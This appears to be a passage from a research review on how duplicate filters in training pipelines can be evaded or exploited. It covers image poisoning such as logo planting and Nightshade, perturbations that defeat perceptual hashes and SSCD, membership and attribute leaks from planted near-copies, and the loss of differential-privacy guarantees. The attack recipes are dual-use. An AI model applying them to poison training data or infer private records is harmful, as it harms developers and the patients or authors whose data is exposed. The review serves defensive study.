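The share of planted images seems to matter more here than their number, whereas Souly and colleagues found the opposite for planted text. Planting 118 images among 30,000 gave a similar result to planting 36 among 10,000, both about 0.4% of the set. The attack on Stable Diffusion might therefore need very many planted images to work in a training set of billions, a scale Wang and colleagues did not test.

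The similarity scores also do not show whether deduplication would work, because a duplicate filter would compare the planted images with one another, not with the protected picture. Each element appeared in about 24 of the 118 planted images, so a filter might match some of those 24, especially if the element filled much of the frame. But the template copies from Stable Diffusion 2 suggest that a filter could also miss them. Wang and colleagues did not measure how similar the planted images were to one another or run a duplicate filter on them.

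*Silent Branding Attack* (2025) describes adding a small logo to ordinary pictures so that a fine-tuned image generator reproduces it without any trigger in the prompt. Human reviewers and GPT-4o rarely detected the changes. The altered pictures remained very similar to the originals, so a duplicate filter would probably match the two versions if both were in the dataset, but it might keep the one with the logo. If the originals were absent, the planted pictures might have only the logo in common, and the filter might not match them.

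### Small changes that defeat image detectors

An adversary who wants to repeat a picture can try to alter each copy enough that the detector no longer matches it, but so little that people hardly notice. Most evidence on such changes comes from research on content moderation and watermarks, and the results differ widely.

Jain, Creţu and de Montjoye (2021), in *Adversarial Detection Avoidance Attacks*, tested five perceptual hashes, including two versions of pHash. They altered more than 99.9% of images enough to avoid a match while preserving what the images showed. Their attacker could compute as many hashes as needed while adjusting each image.

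In *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks*, Madden, Bhavsar and colleagues (2024) allowed about 5,000 attempts per image, limited the visible distortion, and counted an attack as successful only if it changed at least 30% of the hash's bits. The best attacks succeeded on 1% of images for Meta's PDQ, 28% for Apple's NeuralHash and 92% for Microsoft's PhotoDNA. Madden and colleagues conclude that all three hashes are notably robust, which is hard to reconcile with the result for PhotoDNA.

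Requiring an attacker to change 30% of the hash in a limited number of attempts is too strict a test for a duplicate filter. For a 64-bit pHash, 30% means 20 bits, but a filter that treats images up to four bits apart as duplicates would miss a copy after only five bits had changed. The limit on attempts is unrealistic because anyone can run pHash on their own computer.

*Exploiting and Defending Against the Approximate Linearity of Apple's NeuralHash* (2022) counts an attack as successful if it changes the hash at all. By that standard, the attack worked on every image, and the altered images had an average structural similarity of 0.981 to the originals, where 1 means identical. Much of the disagreement about perceptual hashes is therefore about how much a hash must change for an attack to count as successful.

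Results for SSCD also varied. *The 2021 Image Similarity Dataset and Challenge* (2021) measured average precision, which is 1 if a detector ranks every true copy above every false match. Changes that only a trained eye would notice lowered SSCD's score from 0.812 to 0.719 when the researchers used SSCD itself to compute them, but the score stayed at about 0.8 when they used other networks.

Fairoze, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues (2025), in *On the Difficulty of Constructing a Robust and Publicly-Detectable Watermark*, found a far larger effect. Changing each colour value in a picture by at most 4 on a scale from 0 to 255 lowered the AUC of the best SSCD model from 0.986 to 0.057, so the model usually rated unrelated pictures as more similar than real copies.

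The attack achieved this by making copies look less alike to SSCD and unrelated pictures look more alike. An adversary who wants to hide repeated copies only needs to make them look less alike, so the AUC does not show how many copies a duplicate filter would miss. The 2021 test had a smaller effect, perhaps partly because it only made copies look less alike and used changes designed to survive further edits to the picture. Fairoze and colleagues found that DINOv2, a general-purpose image network, resisted the attack better than SSCD, but they could still defeat every network they tested.

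Both teams had full access to SSCD when they computed their strongest changes. An adversary could have the same access when a developer uses a public version of SSCD. If the developer also published the threshold, as Aubin and colleagues did, the adversary would know how far to alter each copy. But these experiments measured only whether the detectors matched the pictures, not whether altered copies would still poison a model trained on them.

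### Tests against real curation pipelines

No published test appears to put planted images through a complete image curation pipeline, including deduplication, and then train a model on what remains. *FireRed-Image-Edit-1.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes a fairly thorough pipeline for an image-editing model, which learns from pairs of images showing a picture before and after an edit. The developers first cluster near-duplicates across all images, then use embeddings to find repeated pairs, and finally apply a stricter filter that combines several measures. They aim to reduce redundancy and improve quality, not to detect poison.

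*TraceGuard* (2026) makes the same distinction, because a planted picture and its caption can look plausible together. It describes a filter that ranks image-caption pairs by several features and uses agreement between the rankings to choose which pairs to remove before training. The filter is designed specifically to stop poisoning, so its results would not show what an ordinary duplicate filter removes.

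*Anti-AI in the Wild* did not include images in its pipeline tests, although images feature heavily in the online communities it covers. Of the anti-AI actions that people discussed there, 55.8% targeted web crawling or training data, mainly through image cloaking, which means making faint changes to a picture to interfere with what a model learns from it. Only 4.6% involved data poisoning, but one poisoning tool for images, Nightshade, had 250,000 downloads in its first five days. Its developers had shown that fewer than 100 poisoned images could corrupt Stable Diffusion XL's response to a particular prompt.

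A duplicate filter may have nothing to match if artists each alter their own pictures. If it does match an altered picture to clean copies on other websites, a rule like Nvidia's, which keeps the highest-resolution version, would keep the altered picture whenever the clean copies had lower resolution.

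## How a duplicate filter can leak who is in the data

Whether a duplicate filter keeps an example depends on what else is in the dataset. Suppose a hospital trains a model on patients' scans, and someone who has a copy of one scan wants to know whether the hospital used it. If they can get their copy into the training data, a filter that deletes every copy of a duplicated example will remove it only if the hospital's copy was there too. They can then test the finished model for signs that it trained on the planted copy. If they find none, the hospital's copy was probably in the data.

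Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues (2023), in *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems*, call this a side channel because the leak comes from a component around the model. They assume an attacker who knows how the developer removes duplicates, can add a few training examples, and can query the finished model. The attacker already has the target picture, so the attack reveals only whether it was in the training data. That alone can be sensitive, for example if everyone in the dataset has the same disease.

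In a test on image classifiers, researchers gave each planted copy a wrong label, such as "truck" for a picture of a cat. The filter compares only the pictures, not their labels. A classifier is unlikely to call the cat a truck unless it trained on the planted copy, so its confidence in "truck" shows whether the copy survived the filter.

### Exact and near matches, keep-one and delete-all

If the filter looks for exact matches and deletes every copy, an attacker needs to plant only one copy of a target record to find out whether the record is in the data. The filter removes the planted copy if the target is present and keeps it otherwise.

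A filter that keeps one copy from each set of exact duplicates leaks less. If it chooses at random, it keeps the attacker's planted copy half the time when the target is present, and the result then looks the same as if the target were absent. The attacker can therefore identify only about half of the targets without many false alarms. Planting more identical copies makes the test worse, because one of them will nearly always survive.

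A near-duplicate filter that deletes all matches removes exact copies too, so one planted copy works just as well against it. The attacker can also plant several near-copies, as long as they don't match one another.

Such near-copies are most useful against a filter that keeps one picture from each group of near-duplicates. If the target is absent, nothing links the planted pictures, so the filter keeps them all. If the target is present, it links them into a single group, and the filter keeps only one member. With eight planted pictures, the filter then removes at least seven, which is much easier to detect than the loss of one.

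### Copies that match the target but not one another

This works because similarity is not transitive: two pictures can each be close to a third without being close to each other. Think of each embedding as an arrow of length 1, and suppose the filter's threshold is a cosine similarity of 0.9. In three dimensions, the arrows could be:

- target: (1, 0, 0)
- first planted picture: (0.9, 0.436, 0)
- second planted picture: (0.9, 0, 0.436)

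The value 0.436 is √(1 − 0.9²), which gives the planted arrows a length of 1. The cosine similarity of two such arrows is the sum of the products of the numbers in matching positions. Each planted picture has a similarity of 1 × 0.9 = 0.9 to the target, so it counts as a duplicate of the target. The two planted pictures have a similarity of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so they don't count as duplicates of each other.

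Pictures with a similarity of a to the target can have a similarity of only a² to one another, which is smaller than a when a is between 0 and 1. Each extra picture needs its own direction at right angles to the target's and to those of the other pictures, so an embedding of d numbers allows at most d − 1 of them. Debenedetti and colleagues altered pictures until their embeddings came close to this arrangement.

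The same is true of text, where two copies with scattered changes in different places can each match the original but not each other.

### Results on CIFAR-10

Debenedetti and colleagues picked 250 random CIFAR-10 images as targets and made between one and eight copies of each. They added the copies to a random half of CIFAR-10, removed duplicates using the default settings of imagededup, a popular open-source program, and trained classifiers on the remaining images. The program's near-duplicate filter compares image embeddings, using a similarity threshold of 0.9.

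The table compares the side-channel attack's true-positive rate with those of two earlier tests, all at a false-positive rate of 0.01%. LiRA, a standard membership inference test, plants nothing in the training data. It compares the model's behaviour on the target with that of models trained with and without the target. Truth Serum plants exact copies of the target with wrong labels, then looks for signs that the model trained on the correctly labelled target.

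| Filter | LiRA | Truth Serum, one copy | Truth Serum, several copies | Side-channel attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.6% | 4.0% | 6.3% | – |
| Delete-all, exact or near matches | 2.7% | 79.3% | 0.0% | 98.0% (one copy) |
| Keep-one, exact matches | 2.7% | 31.8% | 1.1% | 40.9% (one copy) |
| Keep-one, near matches | 2.9% | – | 0.0% | 90.4% (eight copies) |

At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the side-channel attack identified 99.6%, 45.6% and 96.0% of members under the three types of filter. The 45.6% result, for exact keep-one, is close to the expected limit of about half.

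The membership inference attack LiRA did about equally well with and without deduplication, so the filter leaked little unless someone planted copies in the training data. The poisoning attack Truth Serum failed when it planted several copies, because they were identical to one another and a filter that deletes every member of a duplicate group removed them whether or not the target was present.

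An attacker who doesn't know which filter the developer uses can plant one exact copy, which works to some extent against all four. The attack with eight near-copies requires a guess at the threshold. For a guess of g, it works only if the real threshold is above g² and no higher than g, so a guess of 0.9 covers thresholds from just above 0.81 to 0.9. Above that range, the planted pictures no longer match the target, and below it they match one another.

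In practice the attack tolerated a slightly larger error in the guessed threshold. When the threshold was within 2% of the guess, about six of the eight copies survived on average if the target was absent, and one if it was present. Varying the threshold slightly at random would therefore be a poor defence. Training on a random part of the data might defeat an attack that uses one copy, because that copy could be left out by chance. But if the developer trains on half of the data, the chance of leaving out all eight copies is only 1 in 256.

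These classifiers trained for 100 epochs, which makes planted examples easy to memorise. The attack would probably be much weaker against a large language model that trains on each document once or a few times. In the Hubble experiments, membership tests could barely detect texts that occurred once.

### Discovering a missing word

Debenedetti and colleagues also describe an attack on filters that delete runs of tokens found in more than one document. Suppose an attacker knows the wording of a medical form but not the diagnosis on one patient's copy. For each possible diagnosis, the attacker plants passages containing overlapping stretches of the form with that diagnosis filled in. Each stretch sits between two phrases that occur nowhere else.

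Each stretch includes a guessed diagnosis and is just long enough for the filter to match, so it matches the patient's form only if the guess is right. If it matches, the filter deletes the stretch and leaves the two phrases side by side. After training, the model should assign a higher probability to that pair of phrases than to the pairs for the wrong diagnoses.

This attack reveals a private fact, not just whether a document was in the data. It also requires much more planted text. Against a filter that matches 50 tokens, an attacker would need to plant 50 passages per guess, or 1,000 to test 20 possible diagnoses. Debenedetti and colleagues give no measurements of how well the attack works on a trained language model.

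### What a missing copy proves

A near-duplicate filter may remove a planted copy because the copy matched something other than the target. If the dataset contains a different crop of the same photograph, the filter may remove the copy even though the exact target was never there. The attacker learns only that the target or something very similar was present.

Ordinary membership tests have a similar weakness. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference*, fine-tuned copies of the 2.8-billion-parameter language model Pythia on news articles. They tested 200 stories that had near-duplicates, mostly because several outlets had published them. They set the test to wrongly flag 1% of absent stories as training data when the data contained no other version of the story. When the data did contain another version, the same test flagged 99.70%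 of absent stories.

Deduplication did not solve this problem when Liu and colleagues removed near-duplicates with a Jaccard similarity of at least 0.8 and trained new models. At a cut-off meant to give 5% false positives, the test still flagged 99% of stories absent from the training data if a near-duplicate with a similarity of 0.7 to 0.8 remained, and 92% if the similarity was 0.5 to 0.7. Paraphrases with different wording raised the rate only to 10%.

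A positive result can therefore be good evidence that a model trained on some version of a text, but poor evidence that it trained on a particular file. The distinction may matter little to a patient whose record was used, but it could matter a great deal in a copyright case about where a developer obtained a text.

### Leaks in federated learning

Some defences against poisoning also remove or down-weight similar contributions, so they can leak in the same way. Debenedetti and colleagues tested FoolsGold, a defence for federated learning. In federated learning, participants train a shared model on their own data and send only model updates. FoolsGold gives less weight to participants whose updates are very similar, because they may be working together to poison the model.

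The attacker joined the training with photographs of the person who appeared most often in the target participant's data. If the target was taking part, FoolsGold gave both participants less weight, and the model did not get better on the attacker's photographs. The attacker could therefore tell with 85% accuracy whether the target was taking part, compared with 67.5% for a strong test that did not use the side channel.

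*Deduplication-while-Training* (2026) describes a system that finds duplicates across participants in federated learning without exposing their data to each other. This protects the data during the comparison, but doesn't by itself stop someone from planting an item and checking whether it survives deduplication to learn about another participant's data.

### Why deduplication can void differential privacy

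Hu, Sanyal and Schölkopf (2024), in *Provable Privacy with Non-Private Pre-Processing*, give the standard definition of differential privacy, which limits how much any one example can affect a model. A training method A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets S and S′ that differ in one example and any set of outcomes O,

P[A(S) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε × P[A(S′) ∈ O] + δ.

Smaller values of ε and δ give stronger privacy. If ε is 1 and δ is close to 0, an outcome that has a 10% chance without a person's record can have at most about a 27% chance with it, because e¹ is about 2.7. DP-SGD, the usual method for training neural networks with differential privacy, limits each example's effect on every update and adds random noise to hide it.

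DP-SGD's privacy guarantee weakens when several examples change at once. When δ is 0, changing k examples multiplies ε by k, a rule set out in *Statistical Privacy Guarantees of Machine Learning Preprocessing Techniques* (2021). Deduplication can turn a difference of one example into a difference of hundreds if the target example links hundreds of planted copies. DP-SGD's guarantee doesn't account for this because it applies to the dataset after filtering.

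To measure the effect, Debenedetti and colleagues planted 256 near-copies of one CIFAR-10 picture, removed near-duplicates, and trained 128 models with DP-SGD, some with the original picture in the data and some without. They then used the success of their membership test to calculate the lowest ε consistent with the results.

| ε according to DP-SGD | Lowest ε consistent with the attack |
|---|---|
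| 1 | 7.5 |
| 1.5 | 17 |
| 3 | 22 |

An ε of 1 means that one example can make an outcome at most about 2.7 times as likely, ignoring δ. At an ε of 7.5, the limit is about 1,800 times, which is hardly any protection. DP-SGD's guarantee still held for the filtered dataset, but the people whose data the developer collected had much less protection than the stated ε implied.

Skipping deduplication doesn't solve the problem, because the effects of repeated copies add up. Debenedetti and colleagues conclude that developers should still deduplicate, since the privacy risks of leaving duplicates in are too great. Their conclusion is convincing for ordinary training, because the side channel requires someone who already has the target and can plant copies before training, whereas anyone who can query a model may be able to extract text it memorised from repetition. But a developer who promises a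 particular ε has to account for the filter too.

Filtering a model's output to block copied training text can leak even more. Debenedetti and colleagues also simulated a filter that stops GPT-Neo from producing any 20-token sequence in its training data. They added 1,000 private cryptographic keys to the filter's list and recovered about 90% of them by testing which outputs it blocked, although the model had never trained on the keys.

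### Accounting for the filter

Hu and colleagues calculated a bound on how much privacy a developer loses by deduplicating first. It depends on p, the largest number of other examples that the filter could treat differently after one example changes. For one standard way of adding noise, and with the other quantities in the formula set to 1, the combined guarantee is ε(1 + p). In the type of filter they studied, p is at most twice the size of the largest cluster of near-duplicates. If that cluster has five members, an ε of 1 can rise to as much as 11.

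Hu and colleagues expect p to be small in realistic data because near-duplicates usually make up less than a tenth of a text dataset. But p depends on the size of the largest cluster, not the overall share of duplicates. Only about 3% of documents in C4 were near-duplicates, yet one cluster had more than 250,000 members. Hu and colleagues define clusters more strictly, but even a cluster of 100 would raise ε from 1 to 201.

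In the worst case that Hu and colleagues describe, all the examples are far enough apart for the filter to keep them, but each is close to one point missing from the dataset. Adding that point makes the filter delete all the other examples. The researchers consider such datasets unusual, but an attacker can create a similar arrangement deliberately, as the experiment with 256 copies shows.

A possible remedy is Propose-Test-Release, which checks before training whether a dataset is too close to a dangerous arrangement and blocks training if it is. Noise is added so that the check itself leaks little. Hu and colleagues worked out the details only for a different preparation step, which reduces the number of dimensions in the data, but they expect the method to extend to other steps. With a duplicate filter, an attacker might be able to block training by planting enough copies.

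Another approach adds noise to the filter's comparisons. Wahdany, Jagielski and colleagues (2026), in *Curation Leaks*, tested this on a filter that selects public images resembling those in a private collection. The model trains only on the public images, but the selection can still reveal what is in the private collection. Without noise, a membership test on a collection of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images had a true-positive rate of 98.4% at a false-positive rate of 1%. Noise that guaranteed an ε of 100 reduced this to 5.4%, and an ε of 10 reduced it to 1.1%, close to guessing.

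Those results are encouraging, but the researchers did not test duplicate removal, and they left the loss of data quality for future work. Noise would make a duplicate filter keep some real duplicates and remove some distinct documents.

The privacy guarantee for VaultGemma, Google's language model with 1 billion parameters, is narrow. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025), in *VaultGemma*, report an ε of at most 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. This guarantee applies after the developers have filtered the data, sampled documents and packed them into sequences, so it does not cover leaks from those steps. Repeated sequences also count separately, and the sampling could include a document up to seven times. Under group privacy, the guarantee for a short document that appeared seven times could be as weak as an ε of 14, with a larger δ.

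Sinha and colleagues found no memorisation when they prompted VaultGemma with about a million samples of its training data, whereas every earlier Gemma model they tested had memorised some. But training VaultGemma with differential privacy considerably reduced its performance. It scored 39.09 on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion, compared with 61.04 for a Gemma 3 model of the same size trained without differential privacy.

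### Planted copies that remove real documents

The same dependence lets an outsider delete genuine examples. In the CIFAR-10 experiments with a filter that deletes every member of a duplicate group, planting one copy of the correctly labelled target kept the model from ever training on it. Someone could remove a web article from a dataset filtered this way by publishing an identical copy.

A filter that keeps one item from each group of duplicates can replace a genuine example with a planted one. If it chooses at random between a genuine picture and one exact copy, it removes the genuine picture half the time. With eight wrongly labelled near-copies, it removes the genuine picture eight times out of nine and keeps a wrongly labelled one instead. One planted item could also displace many genuine documents if it matches each of them, even when they are not similar enough to match one another.

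A rule that prefers newer pages, like the one in *Olmo 3*, helps the attacker further, but splitting the data into shards can make the attack harder. *Olmo 3* divided 12.7 billion documents into 32 shards and removed near-duplicates within each one. If the pipeline assigns documents to shards at random, a newly altered copy has a 1 in 32 chance of landing in the same shard as the original. With 100 different altered copies, the chance that at least one does is about 96%, and the filter would then delete the original if it matched the two.

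Nobody seems to have tested this on a full text pipeline. Ranking documents by source and quality, as Beam's developers did, should offer some protection, because a copy on an obscure website would normally rank below the original. Ranking would help less if the attacker could post the altered copy on a highly ranked site.
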